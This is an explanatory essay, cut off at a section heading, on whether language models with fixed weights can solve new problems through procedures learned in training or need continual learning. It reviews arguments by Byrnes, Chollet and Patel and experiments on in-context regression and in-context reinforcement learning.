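# Is working out a new problem a special case of knowing? Meta-learning, diverse training data and open-ended problem solving

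## Knowing an answer and working one out: the two positions

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get nearly all their abilities from training, which adjusts a neural network until it predicts text well. The network normally stays fixed afterwards, but it can solve many problems that appear nowhere in its training data. Researchers disagree about how to explain this. Some hold that a model solves an unfamiliar problem by applying general procedures it already has from training, so that working something out is a special case of knowing. Others hold that working things out is a separate capacity, which no amount of knowledge can supply and which requires a learner that keeps changing. If general procedures are enough, training the present kind of model more broadly may lead to machines that do original research, but if they aren't, such machines will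 require a different kind of learner.

Suppose two systems are asked how many squares, of all sizes, an 8-by-8 chessboard contains. The first has met the puzzle before and returns its stored answer, 204. The second has not, so it works out that a square of side k can sit in (9 − k)² positions and adds 64 + 49 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 to get 204. For an 11-by-11 board, the first system has no stored answer, while the second can add three more terms to get 506.

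The reasoning system did not need to have stored the answer, 506, but it did need a method for counting the positions size by size and adding them up. It could have stored that method, since plenty of textbooks contain it. Without the method, it might still have worked one out through a more general habit, also found in textbooks, of trying a 2-by-2 board, then a 3-by-3 board, and looking for a pattern. We can ask the same question about answers, methods, methods for finding methods, and so on: did the solver store this or make it on the spot? On the special-case view, the series ends in stored procedures general enough for any new problem. The difference view holds that at some level the stored procedures are no longer enough, and the solver can continue only by acquiring ways of thinking it did not have.

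### Where a model keeps what it has learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are learned in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to make the true next token more probable. A large model makes trillions of these predictions during pretraining, and the algorithm adjusts the weights once per large batch. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

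A model answers a question through a series of forward passes. Each pass sends the input through all the network's layers and yields one next token, which the program appends to the text before running the network again. The context window is the text the model can take in at each pass. It includes the question, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far, which in current models can include very long stretches of intermediate reasoning. If the text defines an invented word, the model will use it correctly a sentence later, although its weights contain nothing about the word before or afterwards. This is in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task by using material in the context window while its weights stay fixed. The improvement lasts only while the material remains in the window.

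A language model has far less storage for each token of its training text than for each token in its context window. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) compares the two for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model's 70 billion weights take up 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits in all, which is about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text. Each token in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, and the amount of useful information stored there may be far smaller. They still show why a model can repeat a detail from its context exactly and yet retain only the gist of most of its training text.

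Both sides use two further terms. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. It has a slow loop, in which training changes the weights across thousands or millions of tasks, and a fast loop, in which the system learns one particular task. For a language model, the fast loop can run entirely inside the context window. Out-of-distribution generalisation means success on inputs or tasks unlike those that the training data came from. The difference can be small, as when a system trained on 8-by-8 chessboards is given an 11-by-11 one, or large, as with a branch of mathematics that does not exist yet. There is no generally accepted way to measure it.

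### The special-case view

The case for the view is that training on varied enough tasks should produce a procedure for working out answers, which nobody has to design or even understand. Training rewards a network for predicting the next token, regardless of how it does so. Suppose the training text contains N different tasks. Storing the answers takes b bits of the network's capacity per task, or N × b bits in total. A procedure that works out each task from a few examples takes c bits however many tasks there are, though c may be large. Storing the answers therefore takes less capacity only while N is smaller than c/b, and since the network has a finite number of weights, the answers eventually don't fit at all. The procedure also predicts well on tasks that training left out, where stored answers are useless.

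This argument is good but has two gaps. It assumes that gradient descent finds the more efficient solution, which only experiments can test. It also doesn't establish how general the learned procedure is. A procedure can outperform stored answers across the training mix and still fail on other kinds of task, because training never penalised that failure.

The first large piece of evidence for this view came from GPT-3, the language model that Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They put a handful of worked examples of a task into the context window, without changing the weights, and found that the model often did the task and that larger models made better use of the examples. They described pretraining as the slow loop of meta-learning and in-context learning as the fast one. They could not tell from the results whether the model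 was learning a new task on the spot or recognising one from its training, a question at the centre of much of the later dispute, and they chose terms meant to cover both possibilities.

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, drew a bolder conclusion the same year in "The Scaling Hypothesis". He argued that simple learning algorithms would produce general intelligence, without any special ingredient, if they were applied to diverse enough experience at a large enough scale, because predicting across such experience eventually requires general problem solving.

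Some predictions about what language models would never do have since proved wrong. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 overview of the debate, reports that as late as 2020 some in the field thought no pure language model would ever reliably complete "Three plus five equals". Its author also knew of nobody who had predicted that models trained mainly on English would learn to translate. This record is a reason to distrust confident claims about the limits of language models, but it does not show that they have none. Each refuted prediction concerned one ability, and the training data usually contained plenty of material close to it.

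Patel describes the laboratories as betting on the current form of this view, that training on a great variety of checkable tasks will create general problem-solving skill. The optimists he describes grant that models learn very inefficiently in training, at about a millionth of human efficiency per example by his figure. But a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so they focus on how quickly the trained model learns within a session. They apply the same reasoning to learning on the job. Employers often say that a new employee is no net help for the first six months. If six months of experience fitted into the context window, the model could become useful without any change to its weights.

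Patel doubts the last step. Working memory that grows with every token becomes too large to maintain over a long working life, and he thinks compression is part of understanding. People who keep a few insights from a year in a job, and forget the transcript, generalise better. He expects laboratories to start moving what a model learns in a session back into its weights, perhaps by the end of 2027. His doubts are more about memory than problem solving, though, and he credits current training with producing an agent that can work out how to approach an unfamiliar problem and change strategy when it gets stuck. That is a good part of what proponents of the special-case view expect.

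### The difference view

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might carry over to machines, has argued the opposite case at the greatest length. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) compares three expectations about how AI will become able to do a new kind of work, such as industrial design. Economists expect people to do research and development to fit the AI to the job. Researchers who expect language models to reach general intelligence think other AIs will do that research and development. Byrnes expects that no one will need to do it. He points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can "just figure it out". Similarly, a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone having to collect a dataset first.

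He offers the human species as evidence that such a capacity exists. The brain's learning algorithm must be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, and it has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it produced farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. He also cites children who grow up without a grammatical language around them and invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they developed Nicaraguan Sign Language.

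One reader of the essay objected that farming was a smaller advance than it looks, citing the political scientist James C. Scott's account of hunter-gatherers who had long burned land and encouraged useful plants. Another asked whether the standard was fair to individuals, most of whom work under a manager who sets their tasks and keeps the larger project on course. Humanity still got from stone tools to rockets without outside instruction, but these objections suggest that it did so through very many people taking small steps and writing them down. A population of language models with a shared archive might also be able to do this.

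Byrnes took up that possibility in 2026 with a thought experiment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and Byrnes asks the reader to take the phrase literally. If a country of human geniuses were sealed in a data centre for a hundred years with a virtual world to live in, they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks that language models with fixed weights could not do this, however long their context windows. His reason is that learners such as people, or the game-playing program AlphaZero, which reached expert strength at Go from random play, permanently change themselves as they go, and each change makes further ones possible. He compares the models' notes and archives to a notebook handed to a fifteen-year-old, which could not replace twenty years of becoming an expert. He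 also argues that a network with fixed weights cannot imitate a learner whose weights keep changing.

He concedes that future language models might well match what the sealed geniuses could do in a minute. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model that can only write things down and read them again can keep building on what it works out to solve harder and harder problems.

Nobody has run the experiment, so it can only show what a position implies. It also leaves out an obvious possibility, that the sealed models could write training data from what they had discovered and train successors on it. Byrnes accepts that some such arrangement may or may not work, but says that the learning would then come from the program that runs the training rather than the fixed model. That answer is consistent, but it narrows his claim to saying that a model with fixed weights is not enough, and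 leaves open whether a larger system built around such models might be.

Two other critics of the thought experiment questioned its use of the word "learning". One described an agent with fixed weights and a database, which could in principle record the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, and asked why that should not count. Byrnes replied that it is not what he means by real continual learning, in which a system goes on acquiring knowledge and skills after its initial training, each building on the last, but that others may use the term differently. The other critic observed that a system that does learn continually can be frozen at any moment, and the snapshot keeps all the understanding the system had reached. If today's frozen models lack understanding, the cause may be what they learned and how, more than the freezing. This seems right about understanding at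 a given moment, but it does not address whether the snapshot could go on building knowledge by itself for another century.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, arrived at a version of the difference view by considering how to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he separated skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring skill. A developer can get a program to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training on a huge number of examples, so that skill is little evidence of how the program would handle a task it was not prepared for. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how hard the generalisation was. Two programs that play chess equally well can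 differ greatly on this measure.

In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* described Chollet's position as being that language models match new problems against the vast number they have seen, and that no amount of further scaling would let them do the work of AI researchers. His definition is more durable than his forecast, because one can accept it and still hold the special-case view. How efficient language models look under the definition depends on how one counts pretraining. If it counts as experience, they are extremely inefficient. If it counts as part of what the system started with, as evolution does for a newborn, then the relevant measure is how many examples the finished model needs in its context window, and by that standard it can look quick. Chollet's definition requires an account of prior knowledge, but it doesn't specify how to separate prior knowledge from experience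 in a machine whose developers supplied both.

### Running a restaurant

The two views are hard to distinguish, as an exchange in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1* shows. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel introduces in an interview as chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that people who expect language models to lead to AGI would broadly agree with Byrnes. He saw no important distinction between AIs that figure out the research and development for a new job and AIs that just learn the relevant skills, noting that people go to school too. Either way, some process produces an AI that can do the work. In his view, it matters little whether that process is a general algorithm for continual learning or training in practice environments that other AIs have built, so long as it is quick and cheap.

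Byrnes answered with the example of an AI running a restaurant. He argued that people who hold that view, if asked how an AI would come to do this, will propose either training it on a huge set of emails and files from people who have run restaurants successfully, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human restaurant owner ever did either. Such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible, for instance where the right data doesn't exist. He also objected to treating the matter as one of sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data, because people do things that nobody has done before, for which there are no samples.

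Greenblatt then granted that the difference was real but did not expect it to have much effect on how fast AI advances. He thought that people put too little effort into making training material for themselves, and that an AI has more reason to do this work because it can learn something once and use it in many copies. He also thought a restaurant was easy enough that a generally capable AI probably wouldn't need the simulator.

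Greenblatt asks whether the route matters if the result is the same, which is a fair question when forecasting the speed of progress. But his reply supports the special-case view less than it seems to. Both routes he describes may change the AI's weights, so the reply doesn't defend the idea that a fixed model already has everything it needs. His closing remark about the restaurant is better evidence for that idea, but it is a prediction. Byrnes has shown that the two routes can differ in cost and feasibility, but not that a broadly trained model with a long enough context window would fail to learn how to run a restaurant while running it.

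### What counts as knowledge

Part of the difficulty is that "know" can mean two things. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He rejected the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a truth and then applying it. Consulting a truth can itself be done well or badly, so it would need an earlier consultation to guide it, and so on without end. A person can also recite every maxim of chess strategy and still play badly. If "knowledge" means only knowing that, the special-case view fails on the chessboard puzzle, because the answer, 506, was not a stored fact. If it includes knowing how, every ability to solve problems is knowledge by definition. On this definition, Newton knew how to invent calculus before he invented it, and the special-case view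 is true but uninformative.

So the sentence "working things out is a special case of knowing" can make any of four claims, and they need very different evidence:

- Any fixed program knows its own procedure. This is trivially true, and as true of a pocket calculator as of a language model.
- Fixed weights plus a context window suffice for gaining new knowledge, including concepts that the model did not have before. Byrnes grants this for a minute's worth of thinking and denies it for a century's worth.
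- Diverse training data suffices to produce that ability. Someone could accept that suitable weights exist and doubt that text prediction, or any training now in use, would find them.
- The ability reaches as far beyond the training data as human inquiry does. A model might learn new card games from their rules with ease and never found a science.

People easily confuse what a model could do with what it has learned to do, and with how well that generalizes. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites a mathematical result that transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, are capable of general reasoning when they write out intermediate steps. As the overview goes on to say, it does not follow that a model trained to predict text has learned to reason that way. A result about what some set of weights could do is no evidence about the weights that training arrives at,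 let alone how well they generalize.

The special-case view, in a form worth arguing about, combines the last three claims. Its opponents do not all reject the same one, and an experiment that bears on one claim may leave the others alone. Three questions help to place any particular result:

- What was absent from the training data? It could be the answer, the method, or the whole subject. A model that has met a close relative of the problem may be recalling it.
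- Did the weights change while the system was solving the problem? If they did, a success says nothing about what fixed weights can do, though it may say a lot about what machines can do.
- How did performance change as the problems moved further from training? A single success can be luck or leakage. A steady decline with distance suggests a procedure with limited reach, and a level line is the best evidence there is for a general one.

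Blocks world, an old planning exercise in which the solver rearranges coloured blocks one at a time, shows how the questions work and how they can mislead. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reported in 2024 that language models did badly at it and larger ones did somewhat better, but that even the largest scored almost nothing when researchers disguised the puzzle by replacing its ordinary words. Only the disguised wording was absent from training, and the weights stayed fixed. Performance collapsed as the problem moved further from the training data, which looked like good evidence that the models had been relying on familiar phrasing. The overview also records a flaw in the test. One disguise used English words in unnatural ways, so that one object could "feast" another, and a second used random strings that a human reader could hardly have followed either. The distance from the training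 data was therefore partly a matter of illegibility. A few months later OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, did much better on both the plain and the disguised versions, and the overview's author moved significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally.

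## Transformers trained on invented regression problems

Nobody could say exactly how much the disguised blocks-world puzzles differed from the models' training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing all the training data. They train a small transformer from scratch on sequences of numbers that follow hidden rules, so they have a full record of what it was trained on. They can also calculate the best possible answer to each test question and compare the transformer's answer with it.

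In the most studied version, each prompt is a series of pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of D random numbers, and y is a single number calculated from x by a linear rule, y = w·x + noise. Here w is a list of D coefficients, and w·x means multiplying each entry of x by the matching coefficient and adding the results. All the pairs in a prompt follow the same rule, which the prompt never states, and the network predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Training reduces the average squared error over millions of prompts, and in testing any improvement from the first pair to the last is in-context learning. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer trained with a different rule in every prompt can predict y under new linear rules about as well as the best standard statistical methods.

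But when every problem has a new rule, the network has no list of rules to store. An experiment can show whether a network stores rules or works them out only if the network could do either.

### Two ideal predictors

Suppose training uses a finite list of M rules, and every prompt follows one of them. A network could store the list and identify which rule the current prompt follows, or it could fit a rule to the pairs in the prompt without any list. The ideal form of each strategy follows from a fact about squared error. If an unknown number has mean m and variance v, given everything seen so far, then a guess g has an expected squared error of v + (g − m)², so the best guess is the mean.

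For a finite list, Bayes' theorem supplies that mean. Each rule starts with probability 1/M. Every example then multiplies a rule's probability by exp(−e²/2σ²), where e is the amount by which the rule misses y and σ² is the variance of the noise. After all the examples, the probability of rule wᵢ is

pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The estimate of the rule is the average of the listed rules weighted by these probabilities, Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ. Call this the list predictor.

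To handle any linear rule at all, replace the list with a bell curve in which each coefficient has mean 0 and variance 1. The same multiplication gives a probability density for w proportional to

exp(−[Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²|w|²] / 2σ²).

This is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where the expression in square brackets is smallest. For a rule with one coefficient, setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). Statisticians call this ridge regression. It is ordinary line-fitting with an extra σ² in the denominator, which pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

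Now suppose training used only two rules, w = +1 and w = −1, with a noise variance of 0.25, and the true rule in a new prompt is w = 0.5. The first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The rule +1 misses by 0.5, which gives a factor of exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and the rule −1 misses by 1.5, which gives a factor of exp(−4.5) = 0.011. Rescaled, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, so the list predictor estimates w as 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40. After twenty such examples, ridge regression gives 10 / 20.25 = 0.49, close to the true value, while the list predictor gives 1.00 because it has settled on the wrong rule, w = +1.

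The list predictor is more accurate than ridge regression on the training rules. If the true rule is +1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 1, the list predictor estimates 1.00 from that example, while ridge regression estimates 0.80. Training uses only prompts with these rules, so it favours the list predictor. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would therefore fail on new rules.

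### How many rules it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the length of the list to see which predictor a real network would come to resemble. Each rule had 8 coefficients drawn from the bell curve, each prompt held 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The main network had 8 layers and trained on 128 million prompts.

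With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer's error closely matched the list predictor's, so it did very well on those rules and badly on new ones. With longer lists it moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 rules it did as well as ridge regression on new rules.

The researchers located the switch by training the network on more prompts per rule without adding any rules. With shorter lists, the extra training brought the network closer to the list predictor, as one would expect. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and training four times as long did not change it.

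Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had merely stored the list too coarsely to tell neighbouring rules apart. They blurred the list predictor, choosing the amount of blur that gave the best results on new rules, and the network still outperformed it. The training rules also did not have to fill the space of possible rules. As the number of coefficients rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, whereas the number of rules needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

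The previous section's storage-capacity argument predicts that a network with more capacity will keep storing rules for longer. The results partly support this. Widening or deepening the small network raised its threshold, but widening the larger one made no difference. Penalising large weights during training lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

This is good evidence for the special-case view. The capacity argument had to assume that gradient descent would find a general procedure, and here it did, even though the stored list would have given a lower training error. More data could not replace diversity, since below the threshold, training on more prompts made the network worse on new rules. But the new rules came from the same bell curve as the training rules, and every training prompt was a linear regression problem. Only the particular rule was absent from training,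 and the network had 128 million prompts from which to learn the method.

### How widely the rules must be spread

Task diversity, which also matters in game-playing agents, depends on how much the tasks differ as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore controlled how far apart the tasks were. Each task was a rule whose 10 coefficients formed a vector of length 1, which made it a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained twelve networks, each on rules from a cap around one pole. The smallest cap reached 15° from the pole, and the largest reached 180°, covering the whole sphere. They then tested each network on rules at every distance from the pole, with 50 examples per prompt.

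When the cap extended less than about 120°, the network predicted well on rules inside it and worse on rules outside it. At about 120° and above, it predicted about equally well everywhere, including on rules near the opposite pole, some 55° from anything in training. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°. Making the network shallower did not change the threshold.

The networks extended their procedure to a smaller untrained region than these angles suggest, because most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. A cap reaching 120° covers 94 per cent of the surface, and one reaching 135° covers more than 99 per cent. However, Goddard and colleagues found the switch at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the 120° cap leaves out a quarter of the surface. This suggests that the angle the training rules reach matters more than the share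 of the surface they cover.

The rule at the opposite pole of the sphere is also the rule at the training pole with every sign reversed, so a procedure that treats positive and negative values of y alike works there unchanged. A network trained on half the sphere has seen every rule or its negative. Such networks still did worse on the far side, so they had evidently not fully learned this simple procedure.

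The same researchers trained a further 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 rules to see how the number of rules interacts with their spread. Networks trained on a few rules spread over a wide area failed even on new rules from that area. Networks trained on many rules bunched together handled new rules nearby but none far away. Only networks trained on many widely spread rules learned a procedure that worked everywhere. Networks trained on narrow caps did have an advantage when the prompt contained few examples, because they beat ordinary line-fitting on rules from their own caps. Similar switches occurred when y was a yes-or-no label, and when a small neural network replaced the linear rule.

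### Rules of a different kind

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested transformers on rules from families absent from their training data. They first trained a network on a mixture of two families of linear rules with 20 coefficients. In one family all the coefficients were nonzero, and in the other only two were. The network identified which family a prompt came from and predicted nearly as well as networks trained on that family alone. A network trained on only one family did poorly on the other, although both consist of linear rules.

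The researchers then trained a network on a mixture of straight lines and waves. It could continue a line or a wave from a few points, but not the sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated, but if both contributed substantially, they were erratic and bore little relation to the points in the prompt. A person shown a wave that climbs steadily would probably think of adding a slope. The network also failed on waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but broke down as they became that rare.

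Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any general tendency of transformers to generalise. Goddard and colleagues got different results, which they explain by the kind of change being tested. Their test rules were new, but y was still a linear function of x, whereas in the line-and-wave experiment the form of the relationship was new too. They also cite Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers failed on linear rules at right angles to all those in training. Even among linear rules, then, success depends on how the test rules relate to the training ones.

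A proponent of the special-case view can fairly object that two families are very few. The 8-layer network had to be trained on more than 16,000 linear rules before it tended to fit rules rather than store them, and a network trained on hundreds of families, some of them sums of others, might well have learned to add families together. But it would have learned addition from examples of addition, so researchers would still have to test it on a way of combining families that its training had left out.

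Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, tried more varied training data, using images instead of formulas. They trained a transformer to sort images from 30 datasets in ten domains, such as vehicles and plant diseases. They left one domain out of training and tested the transformer on it, with five labelled examples of each of five classes. They report that training on such a collection can match, and sometimes beat, training on a single large dataset. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the omitted domain was probably not wholly new. The transformer received the images through another network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million varied photographs.

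### The Bayesian account and its limit

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. In their account, pretraining supplies a range of possible tasks with a probability for each, and the prompt shows which one is at hand. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026; first version 2025) gives this idea a mathematical theory. It splits a network's error as in the formula v + (g − m)² above. One part is the gap between the network's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one, which better training can reduce. The other is the uncertainty the prompt leaves open, which only more examples can reduce.

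They prove that the gap shrinks with more and longer training prompts, and that the probability of the wrong families falls exponentially with the number of examples. In their experiments, about three examples were often enough to identify the family. This explains why the network of Yadlowsky and colleagues easily chose between families it had trained on.

The theorems prove less than the title suggests. The split holds for any predictor, however bad, and the proof that the gap shrinks covers only a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight. The theory also assumes that the number of families is fixed and finite, and that test tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks. One theorem allows the inputs x to change, but not the rules. The theory therefore does not establish what a network does with a task from outside its training mixture.

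An ideal Bayesian learner cannot learn a rule whose starting probability is zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence. In the worked example, w = 0.5 began with probability zero, so no number of examples could raise its probability. With few examples, the learner's estimate can fall between the listed rules, as 0.96 did, but with enough examples it settles on the listed rule closest to the truth. Goddard and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to their caps. Their networks did better on distant rules than the ideal Bayesian learner for the training cap, which was possible only because training had not produced that learner.

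The networks still had a hypothesis space, though. Above the threshold, the network of Raventós and colleagues departed from the Bayesian ideal for its training list but closely matched the one for all linear rules. Its hypothesis space had grown from thousands of rules to infinitely many, all of them linear.

A defender of the special-case view can accept this limit and propose a larger hypothesis space. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include every pattern that a computer program could generate, so that no computable rule starts with zero probability. No computer can run this learner exactly, but it shows that a learner confined to a hypothesis space can still solve new problems if the space is large enough. The remaining dispute is over how large a space ordinary training creates and how much of it a network with fixed weights can search.

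### Whether the general procedure lasts

A network that has learned a general procedure may later lose it. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) analyses this in a model simple enough to solve. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. A specialised predictor stores all the topics and identifies which one the current document has. A general predictor counts words, and after t words it gives each word in the vocabulary the probability (count + 1) / (t + K). For example, if the vocabulary has 32 words and a word has occurred 5 times in the first 18, its probability is 6/50, or 0.12. The general predictor works even for topics that were not in the training data.

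Learning the counting rule means estimating about K² numbers, however many topics there are, while storing the topics means estimating about D × K. With many topics, the counting rule therefore becomes useful with less data. The specialised predictor does better once the training data contains more words than the D × K numbers that describe the topics. With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents 128 words long, this happens at about 128 documents. One-layer transformers followed the predicted pattern closely. As they specialised, their error fell on the training topics and rose on new ones. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general phase must end as the data grows, unless something limits the network's size or its training.

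At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the regression results. A list of 32,768 rules with 8 coefficients each contains about 262,000 numbers, and the network saw some two billion examples, yet more training still brought it closer to ridge regression. If the same count applies to regression, a shortage of data cannot explain why the network didn't specialise. Its limited size may be part of the reason, because enlarging the small network raised the threshold. The way gradient descent searches for solutions may also be part of it. Nobody can do this count for language models, because there is no agreed way to divide ordinary text into tasks.

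### From a linear rule to an open problem

The regression experiments refute the strongest form of the claim that a network can only match new problems against stored ones. A network with fixed weights applied a general procedure to rules that were not in its training data, with accuracy close to the mathematical optimum. But a linear rule with 8 coefficients leaves very little to work out, since 8 suitable examples determine it completely when there is no noise. The prompt also contains all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and the answer always has the same form.

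Johannes Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars included a task of this kind, fitting the dimensions of a curve to a table of observations. The harder part was finding the right curve, and he tried circles and an egg-shaped orbit before arriving at the ellipse. A defender of the special-case view could reply that ellipses had been in geometry books since antiquity, so Kepler too was choosing from a space he already had. That reply works less well for inventing a new kind of mathematics, unless the space also contains ways to build new concepts from old ones. The network that failed to add a line to a wave had not learned even a simple way of doing this.

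In these experiments, gradient descent found ridge regression over hundreds of thousands of weight updates, and the fixed network then applied it. Someone who holds the difference view can point out that an open problem often requires the solver to find the procedure as well. Training on a greater variety of problem families might produce a network that can find a procedure within its context window, but none of these experiments required a network to do so.

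## Agents that learn new games with fixed weights

In the regression experiments, the prompt contained all the information the network needed. Someone playing an unfamiliar game has to gather information by trying things, noticing what happens and giving up on ideas that don't work. Programs usually acquire such skills by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a network's weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. Some researchers have tried to get the same kind of improvement from a network whose weights no longer change and which can draw only on a memory of its earlier attempts. They call this in-context reinforcement learning.

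### Training on the records of a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on records of other programs learning. They first trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each of a family of tasks, from random behaviour to skilled play. They saved each agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards. Each history is divided into episodes, which are single attempts at the task before it starts again.

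The transformer then learned to predict the agent's next action from the history before it. Training minimised

−Σₜ log P(aₜ | o₁, a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where o, a and r are observations, actions and rewards. Language models get the same kind of training, with words in place of actions. A lot depended on how much history the transformer could see. Within one episode an agent's skill hardly changes, so the best prediction is more of the same. Over several episodes the agent improves, and a transformer that predicts its actions well has to predict slightly better play than the play in its context.

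Finally, the researchers froze the weights and gave the transformer new tasks from the same family, starting with an empty context. The transformer now chose the actions itself. Each action and its result went into the context, and the oldest entries dropped out when it was full. Because the weights were fixed, any improvement between episodes had to come from the context.

The tasks were small. In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps per episode to move around a 9-by-9 grid, knowing only its own coordinates, and gets a reward whenever it reaches an invisible goal. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives the reward only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, whose positions make 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze, seen through camera images, with a hidden platform. Another task is a bandit game in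 which the player has 100 pulls on ten levers and must find out which pay best. The rewards came mostly from odd-numbered levers in training and from even-numbered ones in testing.

The frozen transformer improved from episode to episode in all of these environments. It played Dark Key-to-Door almost perfectly, although training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks. It did nearly as well on the reversed levers as the standard bandit algorithm whose records it had trained on. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to explore or improve. Laskin and colleagues used RL² as an approximate upper limit. RL² is an older method that trains a network directly for reward over several episodes. The first transformer matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13 per cent of it in Watermaze.

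The transformer also improved in fewer steps than the agents it had learned from, though those agents ended up slightly better. In one experiment the researchers kept only every tenth episode of the training records, so that each episode showed a bigger improvement over the one before, and the transformer learned to improve faster.

### A simpler explanation

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these results did not require the transformer to have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. All the Dark Room tasks take place in the same room, and only the goal's location differs between them, so a rewarded episode in the context shows where the goal is. The transformer could therefore succeed by going back to where an earlier episode ended in reward, or wandering if none had. This rule involves no planning and no general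 method for deciding when to stop exploring.

The objection looks stronger given how little there was to learn in each new task. Locating one goal among 81 squares takes log₂ 81, or about 6.3, bits of information, and locating a key and a door takes about 12.7 bits. Everything else a player needs to know is the same in every task, so the transformer could learn it in training.

Some of the results fit the critic's account well. Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to play almost perfectly, which is about enough to include a successful one. The critic could also say that training on experts failed because experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no examples of what to do after a failure. The bandit game is better evidence of a general method, since the transformer followed the rewards even where they went against the pattern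 in its training, although the game was small, with ten levers and a hundred pulls.

The training data also makes it unlikely that the transformer copied the original algorithm step by step. In the dark rooms, each source agent ran as a hundred players in parallel, all improving the same weights, but each saved history covered only one player. Much of a player's improvement therefore came from experience missing from its own history, so the transformer could not have reconstructed those updates. It could still learn what improvement usually looks like and how to improve faster, which is how Laskin and colleagues explain its efficiency.

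The critic said it would be strong evidence of a general learner if an agent trained in Dark Room learned a different sort of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes, from its context alone. Laskin and colleagues, however, trained and tested within one family of tasks at a time. In the discussion under the essay, one participant predicted that models' gains from in-context reinforcement learning would be a "rounding error" compared with their gains from training, because experience that has left the context is lost. This loss matters most in large or unpredictable environments, where a player has to average over many attempts.

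### Byrnes on imitating a learner

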